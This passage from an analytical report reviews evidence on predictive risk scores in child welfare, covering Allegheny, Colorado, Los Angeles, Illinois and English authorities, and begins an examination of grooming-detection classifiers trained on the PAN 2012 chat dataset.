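The model also used three variables from public mental health and addiction services: whether the child had any history with them, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent had used them. The ACLU found that among people in the data who were otherwise identical on the model's variables, those whose alleged perpetrator had such a history scored up to three points higher. Three points can move a family from 15 to 18, where the software recommends an investigation by default. Versions 1 and 3 of the tool also used diagnoses of disorders that can count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Seeking treatment through a public programme can therefore raise the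 score of every household in which the patient is a parent or an alleged perpetrator.

The ACLU then retrained the model without these variables. Its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737 without the juvenile probation records, and by the same amount without the "ever-in" variables. Removing the mental health variables also made almost no difference. The county could therefore have dropped all of this information with almost no effect on how well the model ranked cases, so keeping it was more a policy choice than a technical necessity.

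But dropping the "ever-in" variables would not have removed much of the racial gap either. On reports listing at least five people, the software would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without those variables, the gap would still have been 15.6 points. The remaining variables evidently carry much of the same information.

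The audit shows how the tool distributes flags, but not how many of the flags were wrong or what screeners did with them. Unequal removal rates alone would produce unequal flags, so it matters whether those rates reflect danger to children or the agency's own habits. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study by Baron and others which found that, in the system they examined, reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children facing the same potential for maltreatment. If Allegheny's removals have a similar bias, a model that predicts removal will learn it. The finding also counts against unaided human judgment, which produced those removals.

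The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no answer when it published.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's designers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, studied whether the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children changed once screeners had the tool. The designers disclose that the county paid them to build it and that they still work with the county, though it did not commission this study. The three researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in one group's investigation rate from the change in the other's. This method attributes any change in the gap to the tool, so it assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently at the time.

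The data cover 79,725 discretionary reports made from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the gap in investigation rates was 10.9 percentage points. It shrank by 3.3 points, or 31% (95% confidence interval about 1.9 to 4.8 points). Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap shrank by 3.1 points from 6.4, or 48%.

The gap in removals also shrank. Reports involving Black children had been 3.7 points more likely to end with a child's removal within three months, and this difference fell by 1.9 points. A comparison with abuse reports, which the score does not affect, allows for other changes that affected Black and white families differently. It gave an estimated fall of 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from about zero to 3.5 points, so the evidence for removals is weaker than the evidence for investigations.

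The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children narrowed mostly among reports scoring 18 to 20, which the software usually marks for investigation by default. Staff investigated more of these reports after the tool arrived, and the increase was larger for white children. In yearly estimates, the gap across all reports fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, but the narrowing among high-scoring reports lasted.

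Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated how mistakes changed. They counted a dismissal as a mistake if a child from the report entered foster care within six months, and an investigation as a mistake if no child did. The table converts their rates from shares of all reports to numbers per 1,000 reports.

| Per 1,000 discretionary reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black children: dismissed, then foster care | 30 | 27 |
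| White children: dismissed, then foster care | 15 | 12 |
| Black children: investigated, no foster care | 428 | 412 |
| White children: investigated, no foster care | 370 | 356 |

Both kinds of mistake became slightly rarer for both groups, but both remained more common for Black children. Missed cases fell by about 3 per 1,000 in each group, which was a 22% reduction for white children and 11% for Black children because white children started from a lower rate. The authors conclude that the tool reduced disparities while making both groups better off. That conclusion depends on treating an investigation without a removal as a harm and foster care as a sign of real danger. Among the highest-scoring reports, investigations without a removal increased. The authors argue that high-risk families may benefit from services even when no child is removed, which is plausible, but they did not measure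 it.

The evaluators the county hired reached less consistent results. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. Accuracy rose at first for both Black and white children, but the gain for Black children faded so quickly that they had no significant overall improvement compared with white children. Investigation rates had been falling, and the tool's introduction largely halted that decline, especially for Black children. The tool, or the policies introduced with it, may therefore have kept the county investigating some Black families it would otherwise have left alone.

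The county also changed its rules on mandatory home visits when it introduced the tool, so none of these before-and-after comparisons can fully isolate the score's effect. Findings on consistency between staff also differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners and found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to another after the county introduced the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners, probably too few to detect a change.

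The later phase of their evaluation, covering reports from October 2019 to March 2021, also measured racial gaps. According to a 2023 summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the gap in investigations fell by 32% and the gap in removals by 100%, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap in opening cases for services fell by 92%, a significant drop, compared with 15% among abuse reports. Most of the later period was during the pandemic, which the evaluators tried to adjust for statistically.

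This evaluation, the Rittenhouse study and a randomized trial in Colorado point in the same direction, but they are less independent than the summary suggests. The summary describes a "striking alignment" between them and calls the Rittenhouse study one of the "independent studies", though two of its three authors built the tool. The study's estimates have also changed. The 2023 version, which the county cites, estimated that the gap in removals among investigated reports had fallen by about 70%. The 2024 version, which also counts dismissed reports, puts the reduction at about half.

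### The randomized trial in Colorado

A trial can separate the effect of a score from other changes in policy. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Vaithianathan's research centre developed the county's tool, and she and Putnam-Hornstein lead the research programme that includes the trial. Like the Allegheny tool, the county's tool predicts removal from home within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. It relies mainly on a family's past contact with child protection and does not use the current allegation. Its AUC is 0.76. A child with a score of 20 has a 48% predicted chance of removal, so even at the highest score, a prediction of removal is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

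The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Households were randomly assigned to a treatment group, whose scores staff could see, or a control group, whose scores they couldn't. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams of about five social workers read the report, looked up the family's history and discussed what to do until they agreed. They didn't have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

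Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after the report. Unlike removals, hospital visits do not depend on a caseworker's decision. They combined six kinds of visit into an index of harm. These included visits for injuries and substance exposure, and emergency visits that better care might have prevented. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

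Children in the control group had about 166 injury-related hospital visits per 1,000 children, and those in the treatment group had about 34 fewer, a reduction of 21%. The confidence interval runs from about 71 fewer to 3 more (p = 0.068), so the injury result alone falls just short of the usual standard of significance. All six kinds of visit fell, but the fall in diagnoses of maltreatment itself was small and very uncertain (p = 0.585). The share of children with extremely high harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, which was statistically significant. The authors had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the test for extremely high harm.

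This is better evidence of benefit to children than anything from Allegheny, but it is one trial with modest effects. It was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals, and it showed no significant change in new reports.

Staff seem to have achieved these results by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. Children whose reports they dismissed with the score available later suffered less harm than those dismissed without it, although the difference was only marginally significant. Among families selected with the score available, investigators found injuries about five percentage points more often than in the control group, where the rate was 6%. Investigators did not normally see the score,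 so it is unlikely to have prompted them to look harder.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized a family's history and left staff more time to think about what had changed. When staff could see the score, their discussion notes mentioned time more often, with words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", and mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Staff may also have asked whether another investigation would help, which the score does not predict. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year.

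But the trial cannot show that the number itself was useful. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that any display reminding staff to consider the family's history might have helped, whatever the score. To settle this, a trial would need a third group of households for whom staff saw a summary of past reports but no prediction.

The findings on race are much less certain because only 170 of the children were Black. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When staff could see the scores, the two groups had similar rates. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is unreliable, even if staff did reconsider their view of low-scoring Black families. The effect also differs from the one in Allegheny, which was concentrated among high-scoring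 reports.

Access to the tool also appeared to reduce differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in their use of a statistics program. Allegheny's 2023 summary still marks the Colorado reduction in hospitalization disparities as statistically significant.

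### When staff overrule the score

In Allegheny, a technical fault created an unplanned test of human review. For a time after the tool's launch, database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family had a record, causing the software to display the wrong score. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and examined how staff responded to the wrong ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

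Staff took the tool into account but did not always follow it. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, while the rate among reports that the correct model would have labelled "mandatory screen-in" rose from 58% to 71%. Staff investigated only 66% of the reports that actually displayed the mandatory label, although dismissing one required a supervisor's approval. When the label was an error, they investigated 57%.

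Staff did best when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and only about 30% of the rest. Investigators' findings supported these choices, as more than half of the underestimated families they visited were then offered services, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Staff were much less successful when the score was too high. They were noticeably less likely to investigate a family with an inflated score only in the highest band.

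Human review in this case was therefore better at catching children the score had missed than at sparing wrongly flagged families an investigation. More than half of the families with a false mandatory label were still investigated. An error here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, so the study does not show how often staff recognized a correctly calculated score that was misleading about the child.

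Staff may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They still had the caller's account and the original records, and may have formed their own view from those. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and that people trained with a score from the start might rely on it more. Screeners also did not usually learn what happened to the families they had investigated or dismissed, so they had little chance to learn when they had been wrong to overrule the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which screeners had received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of working out together how it behaved.

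In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if staff had always followed the tool. After the county gave them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected figures allow a comparison of three ways of deciding which children to investigate.

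| Decision made by | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap more than twice as large as the one that occurred when staff used it. Some screeners told the researchers that they disregarded a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty, according to the ACLU's account of the original study. This is evidence that Eubanks's concern was reasonable and that staff were dealing with part of the problem themselves.

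The hypothetical rule is a harsh test, however, because it would investigate every child in the "high" and "mandatory" bands, 58% of all children in the data. Staff using the tool investigated about half of Black children and fewer white children. The county never adopted the rule, and Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the exercise as "purely theoretical" because the designers always meant a person to decide. But raising the threshold does not remove the racial disparity. The mandatory band alone contains 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children, close to the 33% and 20% that the ACLU found for households with a later version of the model. Any policy that makes the default harder to overrule moves the county closer to the hypothetical rule.

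Stapleton and colleagues first estimated that the tool alone was 51.0% accurate and staff using it 46.5%. With the corrected data, the estimates were 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for staff using it, and the researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate.

### Why the findings do not contradict each other

Much of the dispute arises because the studies make different comparisons, as the table shows. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff using the tool with staff before it was introduced and find a narrower gap with the tool. Stapleton and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone and find that staff narrow the gap. The ACLU examines the tool's recommendations without any staff decisions, so it finds a wide gap. All three findings can be true if the tool would widen disparities on its own but helps staff reduce them when they are free to depart from its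 recommendations.

The size of the benefit in Allegheny is still in doubt. In the corrected data, the gap narrowed by only 0.7 points after the tool arrived. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate 3.3 points, but they count reports instead of children, start in 2010 instead of 2015, and follow the county into 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, concluded that the tool did not significantly reduce or worsen racial disparities. The difference between these estimates suggests that the choice of years and cases affects the measured change nearly as much as the tool does.

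In Colorado, Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that staff investigated. The rule would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the tool, and the gaps between groups would have been wider than when staff used the tool. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, children did no better than when staff used the score freely. The simulation relies on an assumed benefit from each investigation, so it cannot rule out a small advantage for the rule.

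The Colorado results also bear on Allegheny's default of investigating high-scoring families. When Colorado staff could not see the score, they dismissed some children scoring 20 who later had harm about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. Requiring an investigation might have helped them. When staff could see the score, the children scoring 20 whom they dismissed had harm only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, so a mandatory rule would have sent investigators to many more families for little gain. In Allegheny, however, the default seems to have produced much of the reduction in racial gaps, because it made staff investigate high-scoring white families whom they had previously been more willing to dismiss. Nobody has run a trial that compares a default with a score that staff may freely ignore.

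### Oregon and the Justice Department

Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its child welfare algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, citing the Associated Press. California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for a predictive risk tool, partly for similar reasons. Dropping a tool removes the danger that managers will later turn an advisory score into a rule, but it does not by itself remove racial disparities, since Allegheny's gap existed before its tool did.

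The Allegheny tool has also attracted federal attention. The website *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections* lists an Associated Press report headlined "Child Welfare Algorithm Faces Justice Department Scrutiny". Scrutiny does not mean that the department has sued or found discrimination.

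## Models that failed their tests in Los Angeles, Illinois and England

Allegheny's developers chose to predict removal from home partly because too few children had died to train a model on deaths. Los Angeles County and Illinois, however, tried to predict death and serious injury. Los Angeles dropped its model after a trial on past records, and Illinois ended its programme after caseworkers had begun receiving the scores. In England, researchers built models of more common outcomes for four local authorities, and none met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

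### AURA in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's Department of Children and Family Services hired the software company SAS to build a model, AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment). According to The Chronicle of Social Change, a news site about child welfare, SAS started with children who had died, nearly died or suffered another "critical incident" in 2011 and 2012, and looked for reports of abuse in the six months before each event. It used these cases to build a score from 1 to 1,000 based on earlier child protection reports, police contact, and records of mental illness and substance abuse. SAS then scored reports from 2013 and counted how many high-scoring reports were followed by such an event within six months.

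A threshold of 900 would have flagged about 4,000 reports in 2013, or 11 a day. An event followed 171 of them. SAS calculated that these were 76% of all the events, so the model missed about 54 of roughly 225. The county's official account, *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017), lists 3,829 false positives, or about 22 for each correct flag, which makes precision 4.3%. Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, thought that so many false positives could overwhelm the department. He also objected that the model was a "black box", because SAS did not disclose how each variable affected the score. The county never used AURA on live cases.

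Nash described the wrongly flagged children as "not at risk for a negative outcome", but the trial showed only that they had no critical incident within six months. A defender of the model objected in The Chronicle of Social Change (*Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*) that children who suffer less extreme abuse are not false positives. The blog Fostering Reform (2016) added that some of the families had a critical event after the six months. Both points are fair, so precision for abuse of any kind could only be higher than 4.3%, but nobody knows by how much.

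Fostering Reform also gives results for two other thresholds. About 30% of reports in the top 1% of scores preceded an event, and the top 20% of reports accounted for 83% of the events. The table combines these figures with the official ones, on the assumption that the score was a ranking. In that case, a score of 900 marked the top tenth, and SAS had scored about 40,000 reports.

| Reports flagged | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra event caught |
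|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (400) | 120 | 105 | 280 | 30% | 2 |
| Top 10% (4,000) | 171 | 54 | 3,829 | 4.3% | 70 |
| Top 20% (8,000) | 187 | 38 | 7,813 | 2.3% | 249 |

If the blog's figures are right, the true total cannot have been much larger than 40,000. If it were above 57,000, the top 1% alone would have contained more events than the 171 that SAS found among all 4,000 flagged reports.

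On these estimates, the county could have flagged about one report a day and caught roughly half of the events, with two or three false alarms for each correct flag. The 30% comes from a supporter of the model, and it would be too high if SAS had measured it on the same records it used to build the score. But the large number of false alarms was mainly an argument against a threshold of 900, while Nash's complaint about secrecy would apply at any threshold.

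### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida, after nine children died there between 2009 and 2012. Eckerd, a non-profit that runs child welfare services, studied past cases to find what had put children at risk. No child died in the county in roughly the first two years after the 2013 launch, but the Chronicle noted that the county had also hired many more investigators. Deaths would probably have fallen anyway, because the county adopted the programme after an unusually high number of them.

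Illinois bought the system from Eckerd and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, without competitive bidding. The software scored each child named in an abuse allegation from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury over the next two years. Gizmodo reported that the *Chicago Tribune* found 4,100 children had been given a probability of 90% or more, including 369 with a probability of 100%. The software did not rate Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle as high-risk. Both died before they turned two, although the state had investigated reports about each of them several times, The Chronicle of Social Change reported.

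If the percentages had been accurate probabilities, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered severe injuries within two years. Nash counted only 1,211 children who died, nearly died or had a critical incident after investigations between 2012 and 2016 in Los Angeles, which has the largest child welfare system in the world.

Eckerd Connects, as the non-profit is now called, replied that a score showed how closely a child matched past victims, not the chance that the child would come to harm. It admitted that the wording shown to Illinois staff was confusing. A close match and a high risk are very different things when harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 150,000 reported children will die or be severely injured, and that a certain profile fits 80 of them and 2% of the other children. The profile fits most of the victims, but it also fits about 3,000 other children, so a child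 who fits it has only a 2.6% risk. A caseworker who reads "90%" as the probability of harm makes the mistake that Meehl and Rosen noticed among their colleagues.

Eckerd also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the at least 150,000 cases it had analysed. But the precision depends on how many of the 4,100 children later came to serious harm, and Eckerd's reply does not give that number.

In December 2017 the director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", as Associated Press (2017) reported. Poor data were partly to blame, as the software did not link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of adults in the home. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) adds that regulations had forced the department to erase reports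 it judged unfounded, so a family with a long series of such reports could look like a new one. The alerts also went to front-line caseworkers untrained in the system instead of to supervisors.

Eckerd maintained that accurate data would have produced different results. That may be true, but an agency can only run a model on the records it keeps. Walker's evidence was a handful of deaths, which can't settle how good the model was, because even a model that caught three quarters of all deaths would miss some children. The inflated percentages are a stronger argument against the system. It rated thousands of children as almost certain to die or suffer severe injuries, and caseworkers had no way to tell which warnings to take seriously.

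### Why child deaths are so hard to predict

Nash's figures include 266 deaths, or about 50 a year. In 2025 the county received reports about 93,000 children. Although these figures cover different years, the yearly risk of death for a reported child would be roughly 1 in 1,750. If AURA's threshold of 900 marked the top tenth, a flag multiplied the odds of an event by about 8. If a flag multiplied the odds of death by the same amount, it would raise the risk to about 1 in 220. For half the flags to be correct, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about 1,750.

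Developers also have very few deaths to train a model on. Los Angeles had only about 225 events in the 2013 trial, even counting near-deaths and critical incidents. The county's current model has 292 predictors. A model with more predictors than events can easily pick up combinations that fit the past cases by chance and never recur. Errors in the records also matter more, because a single missing link between siblings may hide one of only a few dozen useful examples.

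The usual remedy is to predict something more common, and Los Angeles did so after AURA. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, describe the model that they designed and the county has used since 2021. Like the Allegheny tool, it predicts removal from home within two years. About 57% of the children in the top tenth of scores went into foster care, and these children made up 41% of all who did. (The designers mistakenly describe its AUC of 0.83 as the share of test cases that the model classified correctly.)

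Most of the difference between the new model's 57% precision and AURA's 4.3% comes from the base rate, which is about 14% for removal and 0.6% for the events AURA was meant to predict. Being in the top tenth of scores multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome by about 8 in the new model, and it did the same in AURA if SAS scored about 40,000 reports.

The new model also leads to a milder response. All the reports it scores already face investigation, and a top score on a report involving a child aged 10 or younger brings closer supervision of the caseworker's investigation. In the first three offices to use it, the rate of deaths and near-deaths after these investigations was 23% lower than after equally high-scoring investigations elsewhere, a statistically significant difference in the outcome that AURA had tried to predict. The evaluation compared offices, so other differences between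 those three and the rest could account for part of the result.

Since July 2025 the county has also used low scores to find investigations that staff might close early. In three pilot offices, this process flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations over five months. Wrongly closing one would be a false negative. Staff in all three offices had noticed that the software sometimes flagged neglect reports that clearly needed an investigation, typically because the family had little recorded history and therefore a low score. Staff read the hotline's notes before closing anything, which gives them a chance to catch such cases.

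### The English test

The English researchers tried to predict outcomes that were rare but much more common than deaths. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, spent 18 months building models with data from four local authorities in different regions. It published the test in 2020, and *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises it. Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes, such as whether a child whose case had been closed would be back within a year and then need a formal child protection plan or a place in care. Seven of the eight outcomes had a base rate between 2% and 7%, and the eighth had a base rate of 17%.

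The researchers decided in advance that a model would succeed only if its average precision was above 0.65. Average precision is the mean of the precision measured at each real case, going down the ranking from the highest score. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the base rate, which here ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. Later accounts reported this threshold as "65% precision" or "65% accuracy", which are much easier to reach. A model can often get 65% precision by flagging only a few obvious cases, and a program that flagged nobody would have been at least 83% accurate on every outcome.

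None of the 24 models passed. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers had chosen not to judge the models by AUC because the outcomes were rare. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six out of ten flags were wrong. (The article describes four versions of each of the eight predictions, which would make 32 models.) The table applies these averages to 1,000 cases with a base rate of 5%.

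| | Later at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 935 | 975 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model fails Meehl and Rosen's test because it makes 55 mistakes, while a program that flagged nobody would make 50. Clayton and colleagues were right to worry that its failure to flag most children at risk could discourage social workers from pursuing valid concerns. But the summary goes too far in suggesting that such predictions may be no better than guessing. Random flags would be right 5% of the time, and the model's flags are right 40% of the time. In this example a flag multiplies the odds that a child is at risk by about 13, so it is stronger evidence than a high-risk flag in Allegheny, although the model finds a much smaller share of the real cases.

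The 0.65 threshold was also very high for this field. Allegheny's tool would probably have failed it, since only about 55% of children with the top score went into care, and the share was smaller at lower scores. Clayton and colleagues say they would recommend a higher threshold for a model in real use. By that standard, none of the child welfare models with published results seems ready, including the one in Colorado that appears to have reduced harm. The standard assumes that people will treat each flag as a verdict, but the Colorado staff treated the score as one piece of information among several.

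The researchers also tried adding free text from social workers' reports and assessments, which improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Michael Sanders, the organisation's director, because an earlier study he had worked on in a single borough found a sizeable gain from text. He suggested that staff turnover and changes in record systems and working methods make the wording of notes a less reliable guide to the future.

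Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) also found little predictive value in case notes in a small American study, *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*. They used notes and standard risk questionnaires from 277 families to predict which children would not return to their parents. The best model built on questionnaire scores was 86.4% accurate but identified only 16.7% of the children who did not go home. A model built on the notes identified 35.7%. Random guesses in the same proportions as the real outcomes would have identified 20%. These percentages are based on a handful of children, so it is unclear whether the notes were more useful than the questionnaires.

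More data or more complex methods may not solve the problem. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions* describes a separate contest in which 160 research teams tried to predict six life outcomes from almost 13,000 data points. None succeeded, and the most complex methods did no better than simple ones. Clayton and colleagues think that adding cases might improve just over half of their models, but adding data from further back in time is unlikely to help.

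### What English authorities have dropped and kept

In *We need to talk about machine learning*, Sanders raised the alarm about these tools, which he believed around ten local authorities were using to identify risky cases. The London borough of Hackney had already dropped one, made by the company Xantura, in late 2019 because it had not brought the expected benefits. In a poll of 129 social workers for the What Works study, only 26% supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help, and 34% thought nobody should use predictive analytics at all.

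The best-documented failure since then was in Bristol. From 2016 the city council and Avon and Somerset Police scored children for the risk of sexual exploitation, and later also for criminal exploitation, such as recruitment by drug gangs. They trained the first model partly on data from the charity Barnardo's about 1,000 abused children. Social workers, police and schools' safeguarding leads could see the scores. The council stopped using both models in 2023, after staff had called them "not fit for operational use", according to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*.

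The models seem to have got worse because their data changed. The police wanted one system for all five council areas in their region but could not get the other councils to share records, so they rebuilt the scoring on police data alone, without information about school absence, housing and family circumstances. Staff then found that children they expected to see on the lists were missing, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. A child whom nobody has reported to the police has no police record, so a model restricted to police data will tend to miss victims who have not come forward.

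Nobody can now work out how often the scores were right. Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the system in 2023, could not find the source code or the list of variables, and neither the council nor the police appear to have kept a record of why they stopped using it. Gary Davies, who had led the project, says staff placed little weight on the scores. He recalls that most of the highest-scoring children already had a social worker, so the models mostly "told you what you already knew". A flag can therefore be correct without helping anyone. The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called the findings "deeply concerning" in The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) and asked for national standards and independent oversight.

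Bristol still uses a model to predict which pupils will leave school without going into work, education or training. *Automating analysis*, a workshop summary from the University of Oxford, reports that Somerset County Council has described building its own models for that outcome and for both kinds of exploitation. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that it would use machine learning to identify children at risk for early intervention, with technology that the Cable considers strikingly similar to Bristol's.

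### Comparing models with social workers

Defenders of these models argue that they should be compared with social workers who have no model, who also miss children at risk and investigate harmless families. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* makes this case with the Allegheny research and the Colorado trial, but it also relies on a comparison between Allegheny's tool and its staff that the researchers have since corrected. According to FREOPP, a think tank that supports predictive models, a 2026 brief from the US federal government's Administration for Children and Families presents them as an opportunity.

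None of the tests in Los Angeles, Illinois or the four English authorities made this comparison. SAS checked AURA against later events, the What Works researchers judged the models against a fixed standard, and Walker judged the Illinois system by the deaths it had missed. But Illinois staff had also missed the danger. They had investigated Semaj Crosby's and Itachi Boyle's families several times and referred them to a service for families whose children stay at home.

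Nash's memo comes closest to a human baseline for Los Angeles. Investigators had not substantiated the allegation for 167 (63%) of the 266 children who died. The county also rated families' risk with Structured Decision Making, a set of questionnaires that caseworkers fill in. Of 254 children who died, 142 (56%) had a rating of high or very high risk. Staff rarely acted on a high rating unless they had also substantiated the allegation, and they opened a case for five of 167 children with a high rating and no substantiated allegation. The county commissioned the memo after the death of 11-year-old Yonatan A., whose family had received a high rating in all four investigations during his life.

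These figures suggest that unaided judgment misses many of the children who die, and that a correct warning achieves nothing if staff don't respond to it. But they cover only children who came to serious harm, not the safe families wrongly marked as dangerous, so the precision of the investigators and the questionnaires can't be compared with AURA's 4.3%. A fair comparison would give the model and the social workers the same reports, have each pick the same number of children, and count how many in each group later came to harm.

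One of the English outcomes allows a partial comparison between the model and social workers. It counted children whose cases social workers had closed with no further action, but who were back within a year and then needed a protection plan or a place in care. A model that found even a fifth of these children would have found children whom social workers had missed, though some of the closures may have been right at the time, because a family's situation can get much worse in a year. The model would also have flagged closed cases that didn't need reopening, about three for every two that did, if it performed like the average.

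## Grooming detection from message text

Grooming classifiers score the messages people send each other, whereas child welfare models score records that agencies already hold about a family. The classifiers can therefore flag an adult unknown to any agency while the adult is still in contact with the child. They have to check a great many conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Researchers have reported excellent results, but mostly on chats in which adults posed as children and on datasets where grooming is far more common than it is likely to be on a real platform.

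### From messages to a flag

Developers begin with chats that somebody has labelled as grooming or harmless, and train a model to tell the two apart. Older models, such as support vector machines (SVMs), mostly look at which words occur. Newer ones build on language models such as Google's BERT, which interpret each word in the light of the words around it and so may pick up innuendo as well as explicit language. The trained model gives new text a score, either message by message or for a longer stretch at once, and the system flags the chat or the user when the score passes a threshold. A person may then read the chat before anything else happens. YouTube has worked this way with comments and livestream chats, according to Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*. (Other classifiers ignore the text and look only at who contacts whom and how.)

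A classifier that reads a finished conversation can use all the evidence. That suits police preparing a prosecution, but it is too late to protect the child. Early detection scores a chat again after every new message and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence seems strong enough. Vogt and colleagues defined the task so that the system never declares an ongoing chat harmless, because the first weeks of grooming can look like friendship. Innocent friends are therefore never cleared either, and every message they send is another chance of a false alarm.

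### The PAN 2012 chats

Most of this research relies on PAN 2012, a dataset built for a competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs. Its grooming chats came from Perverted Justice, a group whose volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms and published their conversations with adults who were later convicted. (Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming chat logs*, call the decoys police officers, but Vogt and colleagues describe trained volunteers.) The harmless chats came from IRC, a system of public chat channels, and Omegle, a website that paired strangers, and they include cybersex between consenting adults. The organisers split each conversation wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, which produced about 222,000 segments, of which 2.58% were grooming.

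They meant that share to resemble real online conversation, but it is probably much too high. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform with more than 100 million daily users, reports that its users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. In the first half of 2025 its Sentinel system contributed to about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation, and 35% of the cases the company detected came from such proactive work. If a case is the same thing as a report, Roblox detected about 3,400 cases among the 1.1 trillion messages sent over those six months. If it caught only one case in a hundred, and each contained 2,000 messages, about the average length of the complete grooming chats that Vogt and colleagues collected, grooming chats would contain about 0.06% of all messages, a fortieth of the share in PAN 2012.

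The high share inflates a classifier's precision. Even at that share, a program that flagged nothing would be 97.4% accurate, so the often quoted 92% accuracy for grooming detectors would be a poor result on these chats.

The origin of the chats also inflates classifiers' scores. The "children" were adults imitating children, and studies cited by Vogt and colleagues suggest that the decoy chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion found in real cases. Because Perverted Justice published chats with convicted adults, the collection probably also leaves out many ambiguous ones. The labels depend on each chat's source, so a segment from a convicted man's conversation counts as grooming even if it contains only greetings, and an Omegle chat counts as harmless, although Hamm and McKeever note that it may contain grooming. A classifier can therefore score well partly by recognizing which website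 a chat came from.

### What 82% precision becomes on a real platform

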